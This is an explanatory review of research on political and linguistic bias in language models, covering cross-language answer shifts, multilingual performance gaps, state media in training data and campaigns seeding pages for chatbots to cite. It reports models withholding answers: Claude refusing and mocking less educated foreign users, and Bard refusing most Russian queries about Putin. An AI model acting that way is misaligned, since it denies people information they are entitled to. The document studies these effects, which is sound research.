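International disputes are a natural test of language effects because each side often has its own language. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bryan Li and two coauthors in which multiple-choice answers about disputed territories changed with the language of the question. Other results suggest that the model matters more than the language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands called Dokdo in Korea and Takeshima in Japan. The Korean model favoured Korea's position even when the question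 was not in Korean. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), switching to languages such as Chinese or Russian rarely changed a model's position on a country.

One test suggests how studies that find a difference between languages and studies that find none can both be right. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three models, in 112 languages, to rate ten pairs of opposing statements about the war in Ukraine. One pair contrasted Russia's historical claim to Crimea with Ukraine's claim based on its recognized borders. He subtracted agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (most pro-Russian). The score favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.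 A study that only recorded which side a model took would have found no difference between languages.

Across 35 countries with survey data, the balance in a country's official languages also tended to be less favourable to Ukraine where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57). State media in the training text may contribute to this. But Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically, and models' weak performance in some languages could produce part of the worldwide pattern. If a model is poor at Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, it may give middling ratings to both sides, which moves the balance closer to zero and so counts as more favourable to Russia. This explanation is much less plausible for Russian and Mandarin.

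*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested models for bias between countries by swapping the aggressor and the victim in invented conflicts, without changing the language. All seven models treated countries in real conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. This design cannot show how changing the language would affect this unevenness.

The language of a request can also affect the response when the task has nothing to do with politics. For *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming it. They collected 15,680 responses. The sensible reply is to ask which language the user means, and GPT-5 and Claude did this most often, but models often picked a language themselves. When they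 did, all eight chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and Arabic for requests in Hebrew. These choices may reflect which countries appear together in text rather than a view about who is at fault, and the study is only descriptive.

The effect of language is subtler in questions about history. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of the radio in 85% of Russian answers and 48% of answers in other languages. They mentioned the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont in 81% of Portuguese answers and 66% of answers in other languages. English-speaking figures such as the Wright brothers appeared almost every time in every language. Only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact without naming a rival.

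### Models from different countries

A model's answers may depend on the country that produced it as well as the language of the question. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. Asking for a description resembles an ordinary request for information, but the score depends on both how the model describes a figure and how it judges that description.

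Questions in Chinese produced warmer descriptions of pro-China figures, and Western models were more positive than others about figures associated with human rights and minorities. The 2024 preprint *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* compares Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

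That comparison changes the language and the country together, so it cannot show which one matters. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. The Russian model YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, and was probably trained on a larger share of Russian text than Claude was. The title also overstates what the study can establish, because a model can reflect its country's outlook without its developers having chosen that.

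Barmettler found that a developer's country did not predict a model's answers on Swiss policy, and *Clash of Languages* found that the model mattered little. The choice of topics probably explains much of the contrast with Buyl's results. Chinese and American developers have no obvious reason to differ over Swiss health insurance, but they work under very different rules on Hong Kong. Buyl also tested Russian and Arab models, which the other two studies did not include.

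### Serving a community or dividing the facts

An assistant may serve its users better by adapting its answers to their language community. A Portuguese text on public transport should probably mention different institutions from a Chinese one, and Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov. Buyl's preprint suggests that governments may want to support home-grown models that better reflect local views.

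This defence holds only if answers move toward the views of the language's speakers, and the evidence is mixed. Answers about the war in Ukraine do move this way. But Amayuelas and colleagues compared neutral points with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries, and found no significant match on any of 11 topics. In Switzerland, differences between the models' German and French answers did not follow the voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. Both tests could have missed a modest relationship, but neither supports the idea that models adapt to the people who speak a language.

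Language is also a poor guide to a person's community. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Buenos Aires have different parties and different laws. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and a Ukrainian who writes in Russian would get answers about 25 points less favourable to Ukraine on Chupilkin's scale.

The opposing view is that people receive different accounts of the same facts without knowing it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that users cannot object to a difference they cannot see, and few people ask the same question twice in different languages. This objection is strongest for questions with factual answers. For example, whether other countries recognize Crimea as Ukrainian does not depend on the language of the question. Adapting answers to local views is easier to defend on questions of value, though an assistant could say whose view it is presenting.

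For disputed history, much of the conflict between the two readings is avoidable. The models in Guey's study evidently had information about the rival inventors, because single-name answers fell from 11.2% to 3.1% when the question named two candidates. If an assistant mentioned both Popov and Marconi in every language, Russian users would still get their local history, and other users would get it too.

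## Testing how well assistants serve different languages and dialects

An assistant that treats both sides of a dispute alike can still serve some users worse by making more errors, including fewer local facts or refusing to answer. Researchers measure these gaps with questions that have known answers, translation tests and ratings of how well an answer meets a request.

### Why some languages get worse answers

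Models learn languages mostly from web text, and some languages have far more of it than others. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, while Polish makes up 2% and Fijian 0.0001%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Three LLM judges then compared the results with the original English. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in text tends to bring a similar improvement.

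Models also split some languages into more pieces than others. Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly joining the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, but words in rarer scripts stay in fragments. A single Odia letter can take as many as three tokens, because computers store it as three bytes.

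*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the average sentence took 26.1 tokens in English, 41 in Hindi (1.57 times as many), 131 in Odia (5.01 times) and 358 in Santali (13.72 times). A business that pays by the token would pay five times as much for the same conversation in Odia as in English. Users of a chat app don't pay this way, but their answers take longer to generate. A long Odia conversation also reaches the limit of what the model can take in at once about five times as soon.

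Some languages need more tokens than others partly because of how tokenizers are designed. GPT-4's older tokenizer needed about 126 tokens for the average Hindi sentence, three times as many as GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o's tokenizer handled Santali slightly less efficiently than GPT-4's did. A tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English.

How much the splitting harms the answers is less clear. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that speakers of many languages paid more for OpenAI's models and got worse results. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a finding that heavier splitting predicts lower accuracy across 16 African languages. But heavily split languages usually have little training text too, and either could lower accuracy. Arimbur and colleagues also cite evidence that using fewer tokens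 does not by itself make a model better.

Human ratings are probably scarcer in small languages as well. Burkert and colleagues judge that only ten of their 30 languages get dedicated training from every major lab after the web-text stage. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models before and after this later training. Accuracy was lower afterwards in every group of languages, and it fell more in groups with fewer resources. The larger drop may occur because developers collect most ratings in large languages, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

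### The gap in 2026

The strongest models now do almost as well on knowledge tests in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score on a translated multiple-choice exam as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table compares two current models with two from the October 2025 version of the page.

| Language | Opus 4 (2025 page) | Fable 5.2 (2026 page) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) |
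|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The two pages use different translations of the exam, so the improvements are approximate, but this difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 46% to 87%. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, still has a clear gap in Yoruba, which matters because many users get a company's smaller models. The exam covers 42 languages, but Anthropic's table lists only 15 and omits some of the hardest, including Igbo and Chichewa.

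The choice of model matters in medicine too. *HealMed* (2026) compares accuracy on medical questions in six well-resourced languages, including English, with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for five proprietary models and 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B, the best of the other models.

However, a multiple-choice exam may be a poor test of language. A model can pass it by understanding a question in Yoruba, reasoning in English and picking a letter, without writing a sentence of Yoruba. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models reason almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. In their test, a model translates an English passage through four other languages and back into English. An LLM judge then deducts points for errors, from 1 for slight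 awkwardness to 25 for a complete loss of meaning, and a passage needs a score of at least 80 to pass.

The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of five translations through well-resourced languages, and 59.2% of the time on chains that included low-resource ones. The next best model passed only 32.0% of the time on the latter. A chain is harder than an ordinary request because errors accumulate. If each translation independently had a 90% chance of preserving the passage, it would survive all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But the well-resourced chains were just as long, so accumulated errors alone don't explain the gap. The gap was largest for a chain through Quechua and Guarani, where Gemini passed 40% of the time.

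Burkert and colleagues also find that the gap in translation is narrowing with successive releases. The results of their grammar test are much less favourable. Most models did little better than chance at spotting errors, and usually accepted ungrammatical sentences as correct. Linguists chose the test sentences because current models get them wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary writing.

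A Yoruba speaker using the best model now loses very little on factual exam questions. The loss is larger with a small model, and larger still for a Guarani speaker who needs well-written text.

### News in different languages

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity could find current news, which knowledge exams do not test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

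The EBU concluded that the problems occur in every language it tested, though the quality of answers may still differ between languages. Journalists at different broadcasters graded the answers, so a small difference between two languages could reflect differences in grading.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search switched on, using multiple-choice questions written from each day's stories on six BBC services over 14 days in February 2026. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every model did worst in Hindi. The other four languages were within about 2.4 points of English, so the result does not suggest that the models are generally less accurate in languages other than English.

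The models wrote fluent Hindi but mostly failed to find the right page. English Wikipedia was their most cited source for Hindi questions. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A model that relied on the English figure got the question wrong.

That example also shows that some scored "errors" are disagreements between sources, since the 10–12% figure may be correct for another year or definition. BBC Hindi also published more local stories, and the models were less accurate on these in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the Hindi gap shrank but remained. Accuracy fell by 16–17 points when the researchers removed the answer options, so open questions would be harder in any language.

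An older study, *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), tested how well ChatGPT and Bing Chat judged the truth of political statements in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Performance dropped substantially in Ukrainian, and Bing Chat also became less responsive. But ChatGPT correctly classified at least 81% of statements about conspiracy theories in each language.

### Refusals

An assistant that refuses to answer makes no factual errors but gives the user no information. In 2023, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about political leaders in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Bard refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. It is unclear from these rates whether Google restricted the topic deliberately or its filters worked differently in Russian, but either way, users who asked in Russian were far less likely to get an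 answer.

Bard has since become Gemini, so these rates are out of date. Later audits suggest that refusals vary by model and task. In the Swedish audit, models almost never refused writing requests, while in the Swiss referendum study, Mistral Large often declined to vote in Romansh. The Swedish audit used a single language and the Swiss study required models to vote yes or no, so neither is a retest of Bard.

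### Dialects and less fluent users

Assistants could also serve some dialects of a language worse than others. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and three coauthors gave models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the person who wrote them. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English.

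The same models described Black people much more positively when asked about them directly. Training on human ratings had apparently hidden the prejudice without removing it. This is strong evidence that dialect alone can affect how a model judges a person, but the study did not test whether speakers of the dialect get worse answers to their own questions.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a user's education and English proficiency affect the accuracy of a model's answers. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The drop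 was largest for users who were both.

Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. In some refusals, it imitated broken English or said the question was outside the user's experience. It could answer the same questions for other users, so it was withholding information. For highly educated users, country of origin made little difference to how well GPT-4 and Llama performed, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

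People rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies they invented contain stereotypes that may exaggerate the effect. All three models tested are also long out of date. A direct retest would give current models the same questions, preceded by the same biographies.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the closest recent study, instead varies how users write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens used a model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open-weight models on a sample of 5,000. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Each additional point on a quality was associated with a rise of 0.04–0.14 in the answer's rating on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for a tenfold increase in model size. The models did not copy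 spelling mistakes, but they tended to answer poorly organized requests with poorly organized writing.

Part of this effect may come from missing information rather than poor fluency. Requests with low content scores are vaguer by design, and the judge graded the answers against a clear translation that the model never saw. However, requests with worse spelling and punctuation also got poorer answers, which vagueness does not explain as easily. The study supports a fluency penalty in writing tasks, but not the claim that current models are prejudiced against less educated users.

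### Effects on users' own writing and speech

Assistants can also change how people express themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and two coauthors, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts about their own culture, with or without AI autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. They affected content as well as style, for example by offering pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. Indians also saved less time than Americans, partly because they had to correct suggestions that did not fit.

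Because the researchers controlled who received suggestions, this is good evidence that the suggestions changed the texts. It does not show that participants kept writing this way without the tool. Writing assistants can also shift opinions, which researchers test separately with survey experiments.

There is some evidence of a lasting change in spoken vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek reduced this problem by using unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They found a moderate increase in the use of words associated with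 chatbots and no consistent change in the use of their synonyms.

The comparison with synonyms makes a general change of topic a less likely explanation, but neither study could assign people to use ChatGPT, so speakers could also have picked up the words from colleagues or articles. Saying "delve" more often also doesn't show that a speaker's political opinions have changed.

### From a poor answer to a changed view

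Suppose a city caps rents but exempts new buildings, and a tenant asks about the law in Hindi. The assistant might get the limit wrong, leave out the exemption, or use an English page about another city's law. The tenant might also give up, ask in English, and miss some details. Any of these could change whether she supports the cap, even though the assistant never argued for or against it.

Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong answers across models from all four companies they tested, apparently because the models relied on the same kinds of English sources. A Hindi speaker who checks one assistant against another could therefore get the same mistake twice. The effects of these shared errors on public opinion also don't cancel out, as the effects of random errors partly would.

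Studies of the early steps in this process have found more errors in some languages than in others, and have traced many of the Hindi errors to missing local pages and the English pages used in their place. They have also shown that less fluent requests get poorer answers. None of these studies measured how often users switch to English because an answer was poor, or whether the errors changed anyone's political views. An experiment could test the last step by randomly giving Hindi speakers an answer based on either local reporting or English Wikipedia, then asking what they believe about the law and whether they support it.

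## How a slant gets into a model: training experiments and traced causes

Researchers traced many errors in Hindi news answers to the English pages the models relied on. Political slant is harder to trace because it can enter at four points: the web text a model learns from, the human ratings used to train it further, the hidden instructions a company adds, and the pages the model retrieves when it searches the web. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change one of these and keep the others the same.

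### Web text and Chinese state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to trace a slant back to training text. It reports six studies, five of them on whether news that the Chinese state writes or selects changes how models describe China's government.

Researchers first searched for Chinese government-scripted news in CulturaX, an open collection of training text taken from Common Crawl. They compared its pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million Chinese pages matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese pages and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political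 keywords, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary text.

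Companies do not publish their training data, so researchers in the second study looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it finished the phrase almost word for word. GPT and Claude models did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Both studies are descriptive, so they make it very likely that the models learned from state media but cannot show that this changed any answer.

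The third study is the only one that changes the training text. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents. One copy got scripted news, another got unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third got ordinary web pages. The researchers then used the same English data to train all of them to follow instructions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, each copy would give the more pro-government answer about half the time.

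The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra text and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

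This is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model, and that it does so more than other Chinese news about similar events. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, because Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its training, and models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last. Llama's training data also included little other Chinese text to offset the articles' influence.

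The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread mainly to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from the same articles, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated so that they could not tell the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions not about China, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. LLM judges found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models. The result held in the fifth study, which used questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

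In the fourth and fifth studies, researchers chose the language of each question, so these are experiments on language, not on state media. Chinese writers with no link to the state may also write more favorably about China's government than English-language writers do, and a model would learn that from them too.

The sixth study is correlational and covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its official language's speakers. Where the press was less free, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the country's government and leaders more favourably in its own language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so those languages do not make models more positive about every government. But countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, some of which could also explain the pattern.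 For example, citizens who fear punishment or sincerely approve of their rulers would also write favourable text online.

The audits of commercial models ran from November 2023 to February 2025, and companies have since replaced those models. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, has rerun the main audits on current models. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The new models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the old ones. This does not necessarily mean that they learned from more state media, because larger models memorize more of everything.

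The evidence that state media text slants commercial models is therefore circumstantial. The text is in a common source of training data, similar text shifts a small model, and the large models behave as they would if it had shifted them too. To test this directly, a company would have to train a large model twice, once without the matching pages.

### Human ratings

The questionnaire audits gave only weak evidence that the later stage of training moves models left, because base models often answer incoherently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three results that offer more direct evidence. Yujin Potter and colleagues found that 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that the preference was stronger after this later training. Suyash Fulay and colleagues found that training models for truthfulness alone made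 them lean left. David Rozado showed that a small amount of extra training can move a model to any chosen position on the political spectrum.

Rozado's result is the clearest evidence that later training can cause a slant, but it doesn't show how later training affected ChatGPT. Potter's before-and-after comparison is closer to what companies do, but later training combines example answers, ratings and the developer's own rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters' politics. Fulay's result suggests that a lean can appear even when nobody is rewarding opinions. Researchers could isolate the effect of raters' politics by training one copy of a base model on ratings from conservatives and another on ratings from liberals, then comparing the copies' answers.

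There is also evidence that much of a model's political character is in place before anyone rates an answer. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided the problem of incoherent answers by not asking for any. They gave models texts by political parties and measured how well the models predicted each next word. The usual measure is perplexity,

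$$\text{PPL}(t)=2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text and $L$ is its length in tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, or $2^{-6}$, so the perplexity is $2^{6/3}=4$. The model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower number means that the text is more familiar.

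Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages by how well models predicted them, using a related measure that adjusts for the number of characters. The best-predicted family got 4 points and the worst got 0, so a model that predicted all five equally well would average 2 for each. With base models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points and nationalists 0.4 to 0.7. Conservatives came second with 2.4 to 2.6, ahead of both liberal parties and parties to the left of the social democrats, so the ranking does not show a simple preference for the left. Web text seems to make models most familiar with the large mainstream parties.

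The later training hardly changed which parties' texts were easiest for the models to predict. In speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexity of each party's texts before and after that training correlated at up to 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political unfairness comes from the web-text stage. This is convincing for familiarity, which has practical effects because models also translate the less familiar parties' speeches less well. The conclusion is less convincing for opinions, because ratings may change which opinions a model gives without changing how easily it predicts them. For example, "rent caps protect tenants" and "rent caps shrink supply" may be equally easy for a model to predict, both before and after training on ratings, and the model may still learn from the ratings to give only the first when a user asks.

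The two sets of findings are compatible if web text determines which views a model can express fluently and later training influences which of them it expresses. Researchers do not yet know how much each stage contributes to the left lean in current assistants.

### Hidden instructions

A company can change a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, which makes the effects of the change much easier to identify. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software caused its remarks on South Africa in May 2025. Headlines from the time, cited by Waight and colleagues, describe comments about "white genocide" and report that xAI called Grok's focus on the subject "unauthorized". No audit measured the effect, but there is little doubt about the cause, because the remarks began suddenly and xAI itself attributed them to the change.

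Instructions meant to reduce slant can also make answers less helpful. Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to praise and to criticize the two sides of 50 matched pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 scored how evenly the wording treated each pair and, separately, how much the answers helped. The researchers then repeated the test, adding only Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness. The prompt raised the score for even wording from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the score for help from 64.3% to 52.4%. Measuring whether hidden instructions change users' views requires a field experiment.

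### Retrieved sources

When an assistant searches the web, anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence its answers. Before the 2026 midterms, the ratings company NewsGuard tested this with "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers but have undisclosed partisan backing. NewsGuard's analysts, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that had recently been covered by 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified the source as partisan. ChatGPT cited them in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, though each figure is based on only 24 answers.

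We can infer little from these rates about ordinary questions, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had written about. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) also points out that NewsGuard sells labels for the reliability of news sources, so it benefits from concern about unreliable ones. Still, the near-total lack of warnings is a failure, because a voter who sees what looks like a local paper has no reason to check who runs it.

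The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest this may be because the progressive sites publish far more often. If so, the answers could slant left because more left-leaning pages are available, even if the model has no political preference. Companies' choices also matter. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

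State media can reach users through the sources chatbots cite as well as through training. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as China's CGTN or Russia's RT. But an answer can cite an outlet without repeating its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

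Political campaigns have started trying to change what chatbots say about candidates. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature, added a question-and-answer page to his website. According to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a chatbot that had recommended his opponent then recommended him. Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so chance could explain the switch in this one case. Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots describe candidates, provides slightly better evidence. It found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

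*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, describes a larger effort that a consultant proposed to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The consultant recommended writing hundreds of policy pages for chatbots, paying for placements on websites that models already cite, and posting on Reddit, then adjusting all of it until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. A tenant who asked a chatbot which candidate had the better housing policy could then see several sources that looked separate but all came from one campaign. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the report does not establish that the campaign bought the plan.

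There is good evidence that partisan pages get into assistants' answers, but only anecdotes about how much they change the conclusions. None of these reports compares a large number of answers with and without the partisan page. An assistant's developer could easily make that comparison by blocking a site for a random half of the test questions.

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer may be able to reduce a slant without knowing its source. Phan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using a method they call Political Consistency Training. The model writes answers to about 1,000 prompts, another model scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

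Half of the prompts ask how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing policy, movement or person is. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewards direct, substantive answers and penalizes refusals and heavy hedging, whichever side the prompt favours. The other half are just "Tell me about" followed by a contested topic. For each topic, Gemini wrote two answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer between them on a five-point scale.

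For these open prompts, the reward is the product of two scores. The first is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a mild slant and 1 for a strong one. The second is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced and substantive answer therefore earns 4 × 3 = 12, a balanced but evasive one earns 4 × 1 = 4, and a substantive one with a strong slant earns 1 × 3 = 3. Adding the scores instead would give 7, 5 and 4, so evasion would lower the reward much less.

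GPT-5.5 judged the first two rows of the table. The last row shows where the model's choices between US policies fall on a scale that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even wording across matched pairs | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Substantive help | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |
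| Position on US policies | −8.1 | −5.0 |

The slant in wording fell considerably, and the trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on the first two measures. This result held with three other models as judges, although the trained model's score for even wording ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge. Its policy preferences moved toward the centre but stayed on the left.

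Phan and colleagues' second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", is an average over all answers and does not compare the two sides. A model that scored 100% on left-wing requests and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, the same as one that scored 75% on both. This matters little for the trained model, whose average of 95.1% allows a gap of at most about ten points, but it matters more for models in the middle of the ranking.

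The training's side effects are largely unmeasured. The researchers say it preserves overall helpfulness, but their main results cover only political requests and include no test of abilities such as mathematics or coding. A model rewarded for arguing any position without hedging may well do so even when the evidence is weak and an honest answer would include a caveat. The researchers say their method leaves consensus positions alone, yet the judge gives its highest score to the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing account, which may not be accurate.

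The midpoint also depends on Gemini. If its right-wing examples are milder than its left-wing ones, the trained model will treat a left-of-centre answer as balanced. The team checked for this and rejected GPT-5.5 as a source of examples because its left-wing and right-wing versions were hard to tell apart in 55% of pairs. The topics are American, and the test covers only single replies, so it cannot show whether the model stays balanced when a user argues with it.

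### Inferring intention from a lean

Critics often treat a model's lean as evidence that its maker wanted it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the lean would appear even if the maker didn't want it. Suppose 90% of companies that wanted a left-leaning model would end up with one, but so would 80% of companies that didn't. Someone who first thought there was a 20% chance that a company wanted the lean should raise that estimate only to 22% after seeing it, since 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22.

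The numbers are invented, but left-leaning results do appear in chatbots whose makers would not have wanted them, such as those of Gab and Truth Social. The Chinese results also suggest that a slant can be unintended. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to want their models to praise the Communist Party in Chinese, and web text is a simpler explanation. Waight and colleagues also found signs that public health messages about vaccine schedules affect models in a similar way, which suggests that plentiful, repetitive text can have this effect whatever its purpose.

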